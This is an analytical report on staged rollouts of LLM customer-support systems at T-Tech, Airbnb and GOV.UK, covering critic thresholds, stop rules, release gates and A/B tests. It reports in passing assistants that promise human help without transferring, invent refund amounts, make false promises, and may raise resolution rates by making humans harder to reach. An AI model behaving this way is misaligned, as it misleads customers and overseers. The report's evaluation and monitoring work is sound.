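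On recorded sessions, the trained model chose the same type of action as the operator 79.2% of the time. It matched the whole action, including which button or what text, 65.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the larger models T-Tech tried without such training, scored 47.8% and 32.9%. The larger models had only a general prompt and had never seen the bank's procedures, so the gap mainly reflects the value of the recordings rather than the quality of the models. The test also counts most departures from the operator's choice as errors, even when a case has two valid solutions.

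In T-Tech's copilot mode, the model's proposals appear on the operator's screen. To save time, the model can take steps that change nothing for the customer, such as opening a procedure, on its own. The operator must accept or replace each critical action, such as sending a message or ending the conversation. After rejecting a proposal, the operator works by hand until the next critical action is complete, and then the model resumes.

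Each replacement shows the engineers what the model should have done. When they retrained the model with 40,000 of these corrections added to 170,000 recorded actions, it matched the operator in 25.7% of previously rejected test cases, up from 14.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%.

Operators' acceptance of critical actions over a week varied widely by type:

| Proposed action | Accepted by operators |
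|---|---|
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a button or other control | 86.7% |
| Close the chat | 84.8% |
| Send a written message | 50.8% |

T-Tech says the figure for messages is low because they are sensitive to tone, wording and policy. A click is either right or wrong, but an operator can dislike a message that contains no mistake.

The calibration stage adds the critic. The system now carries out the critical actions that the critic approves, but an operator still reviews the last one, which closes the case. The operator either approves it or first fixes mistakes and completes missing work. In the automation stage, the system can finish a whole session alone, although T-Tech can keep the operator's review of the closing action until the system closes cases reliably enough.

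T-Tech's account contradicts itself on whether a person must approve messages to customers. Its ethics statement requires explicit human approval for every message, but in its description of the method, the system can send messages that the critic approves. The description of the method fits the results better, since few support sessions could finish without an operator if the system could not write to the customer on its own.

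### How the threshold works

The critic starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learns from the operators' decisions in copilot mode. It reads the session and the proposed action and answers with one word, accept or reject. The probability it gives to "accept" is the score, a number between 0 and 1. The rule is then

run the action if score ≥ τ; otherwise pass control to an operator

where τ is the threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) traces this kind of rule back to work from 1970. Raising the threshold usually gives up some coverage in the hope of fewer errors, and the threshold is only useful if a score of, say, 0.8 means about the same thing in live service as it did in testing.

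T-Tech sets the threshold with copilot decisions that it kept out of the critic's training. The critic scores these old proposals, and the engineers look for a threshold above which operators accepted a large enough share, for example 90%. This share is the precision of the approved actions. An invented set of 1,000 proposals shows the procedure:

| Threshold | Proposals that reach it | Accepted by operators | Precision |
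|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 384 | 96.0% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 554 | 92.3% |
| 0.7 | 750 | 659 | 87.9% |
| None | 1,000 | 750 | 75.0% |

For a target of 90%, the engineers would choose 0.8 from these options, and the system would run 60% of critical actions without asking. But the target applies to the average. Operators accepted 170 of the 200 proposals between the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, or 85%. This group is below the target and passes only because the more certain proposals raise the average. If the group were mostly one kind of action, such as written messages, that kind would run at 85% precision while the published precision stayed above 90%. T-Tech reduces this problem by allowing separate thresholds according to an action's importance.

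The observed precision could also be high by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore compares the target with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. In the example, operators rejected 46 of the 600 proposals, or 7.7%, and the 95% upper bound is just under 10%, so the threshold of 0.8 still passes. With 60 proposals and five rejections, the observed rate would be similar but the bound would be about 17%. T-Tech doesn't describe such a margin for its own threshold, which it adjusts during calibration using a running estimate of precision and the share of cases that operators refuse to close.

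T-Tech also tested whether the first model's confidence in its own proposal could replace the critic's score. The critic was modestly better, with a precision of 74.7% against 70.8%, and both methods found about the same share of the acceptable actions. Both precision figures are far below 90%, presumably because T-Tech measured them at a default threshold and uses a stricter one in service. They may also be averages across "accept" and "reject" verdicts, because the combined scores T-Tech reports do not match those a single precision and recall would give. T-Tech does not publish the precision at its live thresholds or the share of critical actions that pass them.

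### What a rejection means

The quality of the operator decisions the critic learns from limits how good it can be. T-Tech examined 9,370 proposals that operators rejected over four days of copilot mode. It sorted them into seven groups by what the model proposed and what the operator did instead, had people read 100 from each group, and scaled the findings up to the full set. It estimated that the model was wrong in 43.2% of the rejections. In another 37.2%, the operator rejected an acceptable action out of preference or to take an optional step first. In 6.9%, the model lacked something it needed, such as a customer's photograph or the ability to make a phone call. The remaining 12.7% fitted no stable category.

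Operators softened a message, shortened it or added an emoji, and some opened an extra tab to check something before closing the case. The critic learns some of the operators' preferences from these decisions along with the bank's procedures, so it gives low scores to some actions that would have been fine. This lowers coverage but doesn't harm customers. Wrong proposals that tired operators accept do more damage, because the critic learns to approve those mistakes and the measured precision rises. T-Tech analysed only rejections, so it is unknown how often this happens.

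In 1,899 of the rejections, a fifth of the total, the model proposed closing the chat but the operator kept working. Some of those operators were only making optional checks, but others still had part of the customer's problem to solve. T-Tech also estimates that up to 26% of rejections may stem from how its software trims the record to fit the model's input, which can remove an important message. The critic receives the same trimmed record, so it can't easily detect the omission.

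### From single steps to whole cases

A precision of 90% per action sounds high, but a customer needs every action in the case to be right. If a case requires three critical actions and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or 73%. With five actions it falls to 59%. For 90% of three-action cases to be free of errors, each action would have to be right 96.5% of the time.

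Errors within one case are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands the customer's question at the start is likely to get several steps wrong. With three actions that are each 90% accurate, the share of cases without errors can range from 70%, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 90%, if all the errors fall in the same cases. The 73% figure is therefore close to the worst possible result.

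The results could be worse, though, because the 90% precision may not hold in automated sessions. T-Tech estimates it from copilot sessions, where operators have already corrected earlier mistakes. In an automated session, the model continues from its own mistakes, on screens that its training data rarely contains, so its later actions may be less accurate. But the error rate could also be lower than the estimate suggests, because operators reject some actions over preference. If 37.2% of the rejections above the threshold were also matters of preference, the real error rate would be 6.3% per action, and 82% of three-action cases would have no real errors.

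Some of these adjustments raise the estimate and others lower it, and T-Tech's published data do not show how large they are. This makes the calibration stage valuable, because an operator then reviews the closing of every case and T-Tech can count the cases that went wrong instead of inferring the number from the precision of single steps.

### Stopping one topic at a time

T-Tech groups sessions about the same issue into clusters. For each cluster, it trains one model to propose actions and another, the critic, to score them. The critic may be unreliable in small clusters because they provide few examples, so T-Tech keeps those clusters in copilot mode until it has collected enough.

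Each live cluster has its own stop rules. T-Tech monitors the estimated precision of critical actions, how often operators refuse to close a case or have to correct one, how many customers return, and how satisfied customers are. When one of these measures crosses its limit, the software switches off automation for that cluster only. Operators then approve every critical action again, and their decisions become new training data. T-Tech retrains both models on recent sessions, sets a new threshold, and repeats the cluster's calibration before restoring automation.

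Suppose the bank changes its procedure for disputed card payments, which make up 2% of sessions, and the system's error rate on them jumps from 5% to 50%. The error rate across all sessions rises by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be too little to trigger an alarm on the overall average. An alarm on the cluster would trigger quickly, and customers with other problems would keep their automated service. T-Tech has not published the limits it uses, so outsiders cannot judge how bad a cluster must get before its rule triggers.

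Full automation also removes some of the data that the stop rules need. In calibration, an operator who finds unfinished work refuses to close the case, and the refusal is recorded at once. Fully automated sessions have no operator to do this. Satisfaction surveys and returning customers still reveal problems, but later and from fewer people. T-Tech could keep collecting refusals by sending a random share of otherwise automated cases to an operator for closing.

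T-Tech uses simpler checks for some failures. Every day, its software measures the share of sessions that fail its validation rules, for example because a screen contains an unknown button, and alerts the engineers if the share is too high. Fixed procedures also stop a session if the model repeats itself or departs from the expected order of steps.

T-Tech reports that with this system in place, a new process reaches selective automation within about two weeks. Logging usually takes the first week, leaving about a week for copilot mode and calibration. That could be enough time for a common topic, since operators reject thousands of proposals in four days, but it would be far too little for a rare one.

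### The three A/B tests

In each test, T-Tech measured the average time an operator spent actively working per customer. A fully automated session counts as zero seconds.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Operator time per customer | Published change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227.37 s to 139.15 s | −39% (−42% to −35%) |
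| Older rule-based chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 32 | 124.67 s to 104.72 s | −16% (−20% to −12%) |
| Selective automation with a human closing each case, then without | 17,000 | 7 | 187.66 s to 150.13 s | −25% (−28% to −23%) |

The first test has the largest effect, saving 88 seconds for each of 15,500 customers, or about 380 hours of operators' time in a week. The second test is more relevant to a company that already has a chatbot, because it compares the new system with an older bot that sent common problems through scripted conversations and passed the customer to an operator if the script failed. The new system saved 20 seconds per customer. These savings do not include upkeep, which T-Tech says is lower for the new system than for scripts.

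The published result of the third test does not match the test's averages. The average time fell from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds, a drop of 20%. The same difference is 25% of the lower value, so T-Tech may have divided by that instead of the starting value. The confidence interval, 23% to 28%, excludes 20% and may contain the same mistake. The saving is probably real, but 20% is the better estimate.

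The savings from different tests cannot be added together. Customers with full selective automation took 139, 105 and 150 seconds of operators' time in the three tests, so the tests must have differed in their mix of problems or their period.

In automation mode, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, but operator time in the first test fell by only 39%. If the automated sessions had been typical and each customer had one session, operator time would have fallen by 45% even if the other sessions took as long as before. The automated sessions were probably quicker than average to begin with, or the remaining ones took longer, perhaps because an operator who takes over halfway must first read what the model has done.

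T-Tech found no statistically significant change in quality in any of the tests. Evaluators scored conversations from 0 to 100 on the form the bank uses for its human staff, without knowing which version they were grading. They graded 400 chats a day for each group, which gives a margin of error of about three points for a daily average and about one point for a weekly one. T-Tech does not publish the scores or the size of the differences, so a small decline remains possible. Rare but serious mistakes would also barely change the average. If one automated chat in a hundred lost 50 points to such a mistake, the average would fall by only half a point.

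### Customers who stop replying

The 45% figure includes sessions in which the customer didn't reply to the system before a time limit, which T-Tech counts as automated. If the customer writes again later, T-Tech treats this as a new session.

Many silent customers have received what they needed, but others have given up, phoned or gone to a branch. For example, a customer might ask why a transfer failed, leave after an unhelpful reply, then ask again that evening and leave again. Both sessions would be recorded as automated, even though the transfer still had not gone through. Closing a chat too early can have the same effect, and in copilot mode operators rejected 15% of the model's proposals to close a chat.

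Other companies count in a similar way. Intercom records an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after the last answer from Fin, its customer-service assistant, without asking for more help. *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, a client's post on Intercom's user forum, complains that many of these customers still had their problem. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) asks Intercom to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen period. These individual complaints do not show how common the problem is, but the request is sensible. T-Tech already monitors returning customers as part of its stop rules and could publish the recontact rate for both groups in its A/B tests.

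Operator time per customer is a more reliable measure than the automation rate because it includes the time operators spend on customers who return during the test, whether their visits count as one session or several. It still misses customers who give up for good, since they take no operator time.

Companies also count automation differently, which makes ranking them risky. ComNews' *Сбер автоматизировал рассмотрение более 65% клиентских обращений* (2026) reports that 71% of chats are automated at Sber, another Russian bank, and 67% across the market. T-Tech's 45% is lower, but that could reflect harder requests or a stricter definition of automation.

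### A fallback that lowered accuracy

T-Tech's method assumes that an operator will do better than the model on the steps the critic rejects. The corresponding assumption has proved false for some other kinds of fallback. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a Chinese logistics company that recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. Human auditors make the final decision. The system is ordinary code with about 600 lines of decision rules. If no rule settles a case, it recommends approval.

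The code also contained a fallback to an LLM, but the automatic approval came first, so the LLM never received a case. The researchers removed that approval step and sent the unresolved cases to Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell on all three test sets:

| Test set | Cases | Rules alone | Rules with LLM fallback | Cases sent to the LLM | Approving every appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases used to develop the rules | 993 | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% | 74.6% |
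| Cases set aside for testing | 1,462 | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% | 76.6% |
| A recent week | 894 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% | 74.6% |

The first fall amounts to about ten cases and could be chance. The other two are less likely to be chance, because they are large given how few cases went to the LLM. Dividing each loss by the share of cases sent to the LLM shows that the LLM was about 19 and 22 percentage points less accurate on those cases than automatic approval. On these two sets, the system with its fallback was less accurate overall than approving every appeal.

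Zha and colleagues attribute the increase in errors to the LLM's tendency to reject appeals. Auditors approve about 75% of appeals, so approval is a good guess when the evidence is unclear, but the LLM rejected too many of these cases. This explanation fits the first two test sets. But on the recent week, wrong rejections rose by only 10 while total errors rose by about 38, so either wrong approvals also rose or one of the published counts is wrong.

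A threshold on the rule system's confidence would not have fixed the fallback, because the system was often confident when it was wrong. On a separate set of 139 cases, it reported high confidence in 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. T-Tech's critic, though flawed, separates good proposals from bad ones better than this confidence score does.

On the same 139 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 without any rules reached 82.7%, while the rule system reached 74.1%, so the result does not mean that LLMs are bad at this work. A fallback can evidently perform well on one set of cases but poorly on the cases that reach it. The auditors also saw the system's recommendation before deciding, which may have drawn them towards it and made its accuracy look higher than it was.

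The formula in *READY or Not* shows how much this matters:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the fallback

If a system keeps 80% of cases and gets 90% of them right, it answers 72% of all cases correctly. To reach 85% overall, the fallback must get another 13% of all cases right, which is 65% of the cases it receives. An organisation has to measure the fallback's accuracy on those cases rather than on all cases, because the router or critic sends it the difficult ones. It also has to measure again when the threshold changes, because the mix of cases sent to the fallback changes too.

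Such a test can go wrong. In the first trial of the LLM fallback, a network setting made every call to the model fail, and the code approved the cases as before. Accuracy barely changed, so the fallback appeared harmless. The researchers saw the losses only after they found and corrected the fault. A test of a fallback should therefore record whether the fallback ran and compare it with the simplest alternative, which here was to approve the case.

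The fallback to human operators needs testing as well as the automation. T-Tech's A/B tests include the sessions that operators took over, and the same pool of operators served both groups, so the overall results cover both. T-Tech does not report quality separately for the sessions that operators took over. An operator who takes over after three automated steps also has to deal with any mistakes the model has made, and grading these sessions separately would show how often operators notice and fix them.

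## Airbnb: replacing an assistant that is already in service

T-Tech compared its system with human operators and an older scripted bot. Airbnb, the online marketplace for holiday rentals, replaced one LLM assistant with another in early 2026, when its support service was handling millions of conversations a month. A staged release is easier when an assistant is already in service, because engineers can compare the new version with the old one and send users back to the old one if the new one fails. But the new version can also do harm if it is worse at something the old one did well.

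### From half of US users to more than 50 languages

In May 2025, half of Airbnb's US users had its assistant, and the rest got it later. The assistant reduced the need for human agents by about 15%, according to Airbnb's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). If Airbnb chose the first half at random, the other half was a fair comparison group for that figure.

The company also widened what the assistant could do. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that it would identify the reservation a customer wanted to cancel and cancel it, instead of only explaining how, as Fortune (2025) reported. By November, customers could cancel or change bookings in the chat.

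In February 2026, the assistant was handling about a third of support tickets in North America without a human, according to *AI Agents Handle 30% of Airbnb Customer Support Tickets* (Willing, 2026). Airbnb expected to pass 30% worldwide within a year, counting chat and voice in every language its human agents speak. By the second quarter, the assistant worked in more than 50 languages, according to Airbnb's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In November, the company was still preparing to add voice support in the United States, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Airbnb accélère sa croissance et renforce ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026).

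### Two ways of counting resolved issues

The assistant's resolution rate seems to have risen and then fallen in 2026. It resolved just over 40% of issues without a human in the first quarter, according to CXM's *Airbnb Claims “Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel”* (2026), and nearly 45% in the second, according to Airbnb's letter for that quarter. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James put the third-quarter rate at about 40%, according to Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026).

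The same analysts, however, gave the second-quarter rate as 33%. Their figure is lower because it covers all customer support issues, while Airbnb's 45% for that quarter covers only "issues that begin with our AI assistant". Customer Experience Dive (2026) compares the first-quarter and second-quarter rates on Airbnb's narrower basis.

| Period | Resolved without a human | Requests counted |
|---|---|---|
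| Early 2026 | About a third | Tickets in North America |
| First quarter of 2026 | Just over 40% | Issues that began with the assistant |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Nearly 45% | Issues that began with the assistant |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 33% | All support issues |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 40% | All support issues |

On the only measure available for both the second and third quarters, the rate rose by seven points. If the assistant can resolve only issues that begin with it, the two second-quarter figures also show how many did:

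share that began with the assistant = 33% / 45% ≈ 73%

If that share stayed the same in the third quarter, the assistant resolved about 55% of the issues it received. If it still resolved only 45% of those issues, about 89% of all issues must have started with it. The assistant could have become better at solving problems, or Airbnb could have sent a larger share of customers to it first.

In the first three quarters of 2026, Airbnb's support cost per booking was 10%, 16% and 17% lower than a year earlier. The Raymond James analysts credit AI with most of the third-quarter reduction, while Airbnb credits the assistant with only part of the second-quarter reduction. Airbnb's letter also describes a new login process that reduces support contacts. Preventing these contacts lowers the cost per booking, but they are not counted in any resolution rate.

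### Support staff grade the suggestions

Airbnb also uses LLMs to suggest replies to its support staff, and has tested a way of learning from their reactions. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 staff members handled more than 5,000 cases from US customers. For each case, they saw two suggested replies in random order and recorded which was better and by how much. They also noted whether they would use the reply and why, whether the help documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing. The written reasons address a problem in T-Tech's data, where a rejection could mean either that the action was wrong or that the operator preferred a different one.

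Airbnb retrained its models on these judgments, and the score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882. Retraining on labels that people had made outside live work raised it to 0.868, so more than half of the gain came simply from having new labels. The larger practical benefit was speed, because updating the models took weeks instead of three months.

The pilot also showed that a reply can be better than the alternative without being good enough to send. When the engineers trained a model on the replies that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the references it chose matched the staff's choices less closely. When they trained only on preferred replies that staff had also chosen to use, helpfulness reached 0.718 and the references matched better than before.

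Staff can record most of these judgments after the conversation, except for missing information. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the missing-information reports that staff made during the conversation, but only 63.9% of those made afterwards. The pilot used a messaging service that allowed hours for a reply, so staff had more time to report during the conversation than they would in a live chat.

### Separating decisions from wording

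The customer-facing assistant that Airbnb replaced used one LLM to decide what to do and write the reply in a single pass. Other software first collected help articles, the customer's details and the available actions. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design made mistakes hard to trace. If the assistant showed the wrong booking, engineers could not easily tell whether the search, the decision or the wording was at fault. The model could also write that a human agent would help without transferring the customer to one.

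The new system, Dynamic Response, divides the work between two models, a planner and a writer. The planner is the same kind of model as the old assistant, but it only makes decisions. It takes up to three steps, using a fixed set of tools. For example, if a customer writes that they can't travel next weekend, the planner can retrieve their bookings and the cancellation policy, select the right booking, and choose an action card, which starts a set procedure such as a cancellation. It then passes its decisions and the supporting information to the writer, a smaller model that composes the reply. The writer cannot choose a different action, look anything up or start a handoff.

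This records each handoff as a decision with a reason code, so engineers can count handoffs and examine them by topic. It also lets ordinary code check each reply before the customer sees it. The code confirms that every article, action and type of account data the reply refers to was in the planner's list, and it rejects a card for any booking the planner did not select. It cannot tell whether the planner selected the right booking, so Airbnb measures that separately.

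If the planner runs out of steps or makes an invalid request, the system falls back to a cautious reply based on the information already collected. It logs what triggered each fallback, so engineers can tell a technical fault, such as a timeout, from a case where no suitable action existed. A log like this would have revealed the broken connection that made the LLM fallback at the Chinese logistics company look harmless.

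Airbnb introduced the design in two steps. At first, the planner made a single decision from information that the existing software had collected. Once this worked, the engineers let the planner choose what to look up.

### Six release gates

Airbnb set six requirements for the launch. The table compares them with both systems' results. The response times come from English conversations in a later live test, and the other results come from recorded requests.

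| Measure | Gate | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | At most 1% | Not published | Not published |
| Correctness | At least 90% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| Support from the retrieved information | At least 75% | 89.8% | 87.6% |
| Action cards shown wrongly | At most 7% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Suitable action cards that the system shows | At least 60% | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Time within which 90% of replies arrive | At most 10 s | 9.4 s | 7.3 s |

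The new system passes the five gates with published results, but it scores below the old one on three of them. Because the gates are fixed, a replacement could have scored almost 15 points below the old one on support from the retrieved information and still passed. When users already have a working assistant, a second set of gates could limit how far the new version's scores may fall below the old one's.

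The margin on correctness is also small. The score comes from about 1,000 turns, each consisting of a customer message and the reply. That sample size gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 93%, before counting errors by the LLM judges that graded the answers. Airbnb checks each judge against experts' labels before using it. Zhao and colleagues do not present the scores as proof of a difference between the systems.

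Airbnb chose which version to release based on its 7% limit on the rate of wrong action cards. One set of planner instructions almost matched the old system's overall balance between showing suitable cards and avoiding wrong ones, but it showed wrong cards at a rate of 8.0%. Airbnb released a more cautious version with a rate of 5.5%, which missed more of the suitable cards.

In the released version, 17.5% of displayed cards are wrong, a share that neither rate measures. The gate's rates are evidently calculated over a larger group, such as all turns, so a card that a customer sees is more likely to be wrong than the 5.5% suggests.

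### What the shadow test found

In the shadow test, the engineers compared the two systems' decisions on identical requests. The systems differed most in choosing the reservation a customer was asking about. Precision, the share of selected reservations that were right, rose from 8.3% to 89.1%. Recall, the share of needed reservations that the system found, fell from 75.2% to 67.3%.

For every 100 reservations that customers needed, the old system selected 75 correctly and made about 830 wrong selections. The new one selected 67 correctly and made about eight wrong selections, which is better overall if an unwanted card does even slight harm. The results for listings, the pages that describe each home, are less favourable. Precision rose from 9.0% to 73.3%, but recall fell from 87.7% to 58.5%.

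Zhao and colleagues examined 6,945 turns in which the old system had named a booking or listing and the new one selected none. The new system still gave a correct general answer in 47.75% of these turns, asked a clarifying question in 1.43% and turned to a human in 3.87%. In the remaining 47%, it gave a general answer that was not fully correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge these turns as a weakness, though the net loss is unclear because there is no matching figure for the old system. Part of the weakness is the planner's failure to ask questions. Given a message such as "I need to change my trip", it could choose the wrong policy instead of asking which change the customer meant.

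The new system selected fewer bookings to avoid misleading replies, but on those same turns it still referred to a wrong booking or listing in 1.01% of replies, compared with 0.20% for the old system. Both rates are low, though the new one is about five times as high.

The check on actions worked better. In 2.14% of turns, the old system referred to unavailable actions, while the new system's replies never did. This result excludes invalid actions that the code blocked and logged separately before they would have reached the customer. Zhao and colleagues did not test a single-model assistant with equally strict checks, so some of the benefit may not require two models.

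The smaller writer made the replies worse in other ways. The score for style and tone fell from 76.2 to 68.5, and repetition became more common. Errors in attributing facts to the customer's account data rose from 0.12% to 6.19%. Some of these were correct summaries with an incomplete reference, but in others the writer supplied a value that wasn't in the data. The code can reject an unknown type of data, but it can't always detect a wrong value for a known type, such as a wrong refund amount.

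Separating the models did not make the answers more correct. Airbnb had already improved correctness from 82.5% to 93% on another test by training its own models on support cases. Both systems in the shadow test had this training.

### A version that passed on correctness but not on risk

Before widening the release, Airbnb had 28 people review 1,173 of the new system's conversations, with two labels for each. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in one in 390 conversations. Common problems included misreading what the customer wanted and missing a reason to bring in a human.

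One development version passed the checks that its answers were correct and supported by retrieved information but failed an internal risk gate, and Airbnb did not widen its release. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the risk or publish the threshold. As with T-Tech's quality scores, a good average correctness score can hide a rare but serious mistake, such as a reply that describes the refund policy accurately and then promises money that the customer will not receive.

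Airbnb also ran automatic risk detectors on both systems' replies to recorded requests. The detectors flagged risks related to cancellations and refunds in 7.6% of the old system's replies and 8.4% of the new one's. The difference could be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a real increase of about two percentage points. The detectors flagged false promises in 1.2% of each system's replies.

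Six testers also tried to make the new assistant misbehave. When they checked the old assistant for 24 of the problems they had found, all 24 occurred. The replacement therefore probably introduced no new kind of weakness, but customers were already exposed to the existing weaknesses.

### The live test at 5%

Airbnb then ran an A/B test. Its 5% stage, which ended on 5 March 2026, had 1,328 users on the old system and 1,346 on the new one.

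| Measure | Old system | New system | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that transfer a customer who asked for a human | 5.60% | 3.08% | −2.5 (−4.1 to −0.9) |
| Replies that offer a human | 9.56% | 2.49% | −7.1 (−8.1 to −5.8) |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% | −0.4 (not published) |

The share of problems that customers solved without a human rose by 5.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the test was too small to show whether the new system helped. In a longer test, from 24 February to 14 April, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, the share rose by 1.77 points for English and 1.80 for Spanish and French combined. These gains are very unlikely to be due to chance.

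The first estimate was almost three times the later one, a common result in small tests. If about 40% of customers solve their problem without a human, detecting a gain of 1.8 points requires about 11,700 users per group, nearly nine times as many as the 5% stage had. A company that relied on the first estimate to expand the system would have expected far too large a saving.

Airbnb's public figures show that its resolution rate for issues that began with the assistant rose from just over 40% in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly 45% in the second. If the later result is based on the same definition of a solved issue, replacing the system explains less than half of that rise. Airbnb was also adding languages and kinds of request during this period.

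### Do fewer offers mean less help?

An assistant can raise its resolution rate by making a human harder to reach. In the longer test, the share of sessions in which the assistant offered or arranged contact with a human fell by 1.68 percentage points for English and 1.77 for Spanish and French, and the share of self-solved sessions rose by almost exactly as much. This could be because the new system solved more problems, or because some customers gave up and Airbnb counted their problems as solved.

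The steady handoff rate is the main evidence against the second explanation. The old assistant often offered a human when the customer had not asked for one, and removing those offers barely changed how many customers reached one. The shadow test is further evidence, since the new system also transferred nearly all the customers whom the old system had transferred at their request.

However, Zhao and colleagues give no confidence interval for the handoff rate. If the rate is per user, groups of this size leave a margin of error of about two percentage points, so handoffs could have fallen from 8.6% to about 6%.

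Airbnb has other safeguards that do not depend on the planner. Identity checks and other safety-sensitive requests always go to a human. Separate models detect safety problems, attempts to manipulate the assistant and inappropriate content. When they flag a conversation, ordinary code transfers it regardless of the planner's output. Airbnb sets the safety detector to catch as many real cases as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. Customers can ask for a human at any point, and a follow-up team reviews flagged conversations and contacts customers afterwards.

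These detectors still miss some cases, and the misses are hard to count. Apart from general safety concerns, each sensitive category makes up well under 0.1% of turns, so a sample of 1,000 turns would probably contain no examples of a given category. Airbnb therefore monitors these categories in service instead of estimating their error rates from the shadow test.

Some of the offers that disappeared were for significant problems. Zhao and colleagues classified the cases in which the old system had offered a human and the new one resolved the request without doing so. Technical errors made up 29.3% of these cases, problems with check-in or access 12.9%, and unresponsive hosts 8.8%. A guest outside a locked flat may need a person even when a help article covers the situation, and may not know that they can ask for one. Airbnb could run the old assistant silently on new conversations, identify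 those in which it would have offered a human, and measure how many of those customers contact support again.

### Expansion, rollback and running costs

Airbnb expanded the new system by region and language. During the live test, it served English, Spanish and French, while an older bot handled requests in German, Italian, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Chinese. One week of the test included 15,654 turns in English but only 333 in French. Offers of a human clearly fell in both languages. Transfers after a request for a human also fell in both, but the fall in French could have been chance. As with rare request types, changes are harder to confirm in languages with less traffic.

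The engineers kept the old system available for rollback throughout the migration. Because they log the planner, the tools, the writer and the final checks separately, they can roll back only the part that failed. If a new writer starts producing made-up refund amounts, they can restore the previous writer and keep an improved planner. They make changes on a weekly schedule and run a changed tool in shadow mode before customers use it.

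This flexibility adds work, because Airbnb has to run a second model and keep the tools, the planner's instructions and the checks compatible. Shadow tests also add computing costs, because two systems process the same requests. Airbnb limits these costs by running models with downloadable weights on its own hardware. It estimates the annual cost at about $200,000, compared with $6 million for the same service from an outside provider, though the lower figure excludes engineers' pay. Zhao and colleagues expect separate models to be less worthwhile where wrong decisions do little harm, or where a company's policies change faster than its engineers can update the tools.

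## Government information chatbots in the United Kingdom and New York City

Unlike Airbnb's new assistant, GOV.UK Chat had no predecessor to be judged against. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other dealings with the British government. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023. Two months later, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, its new website for city services. Both chatbots answer from official web pages, and neither can submit an application or change a record. The British team spent 32 months on development and trials before offering its chatbot to everyone with the government's app. New York's chatbot was open to the public from the start, and six months later journalists found it telling businesses that they could break the law.

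### A larger audience at each stage

The 2023 experiment had five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users then tested it, and because the results were positive, the team invited 1,000 people.

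Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the chatbot's answers useful, but experts who graded a sample found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. A few answers presented false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team worked on these problems for most of the following year before the next test.

The private beta of GOV.UK Chat began in November 2024. The team linked to the chatbot from selected business pages and admitted people from a waiting list (Government Digital Service, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). A smaller test inside the GOV.UK app followed in 2025. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of both tests.

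| Stage | Who could use the chatbot | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, phases 1 to 3 | Government staff | Not published |
| 2023, phase 4 | A dozen users | Not published |
| 2023, phase 5 | 1,000 invited users | Not published |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | Visitors to selected business pages, from a waiting list | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions |
| App test, 2025 | 641 testers with iPhones | 2,670 questions in four weeks |
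| Unannounced release, 26 March 2026 | All users of the app | More than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions by mid-May |
| Launch, 14 May 2026 | All users of the app, now with publicity | Not published |

For the seven weeks before the launch, every app user could open the chatbot, but the government did not publicise it. It received about 300 questions a day, based on totals in the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in mid-May (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026), so about 1.4% of them had tried the chatbot.

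An unannounced release keeps the number of users small, as a canary release does, but gives engineers less control over that number. One popular news story could have sent thousands of people to GOV.UK Chat in a day. The people who found it on their own were probably more comfortable with new technology than the average app user. The team reports the same performance as in the app test but publishes no separate figures for these weeks.

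The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) says that on 19 August 2026 GOV.UK Chat was available in the app and the team still called it experimental. The team had planned to start testing it across the GOV.UK website later that year.

### From question to answer

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes five steps that a question goes through. A first filter blocks inappropriate questions. The software also rejects phone numbers and other common kinds of personal data.

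An LLM router then classifies each remaining message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer, and selects one of a fixed set of responses.

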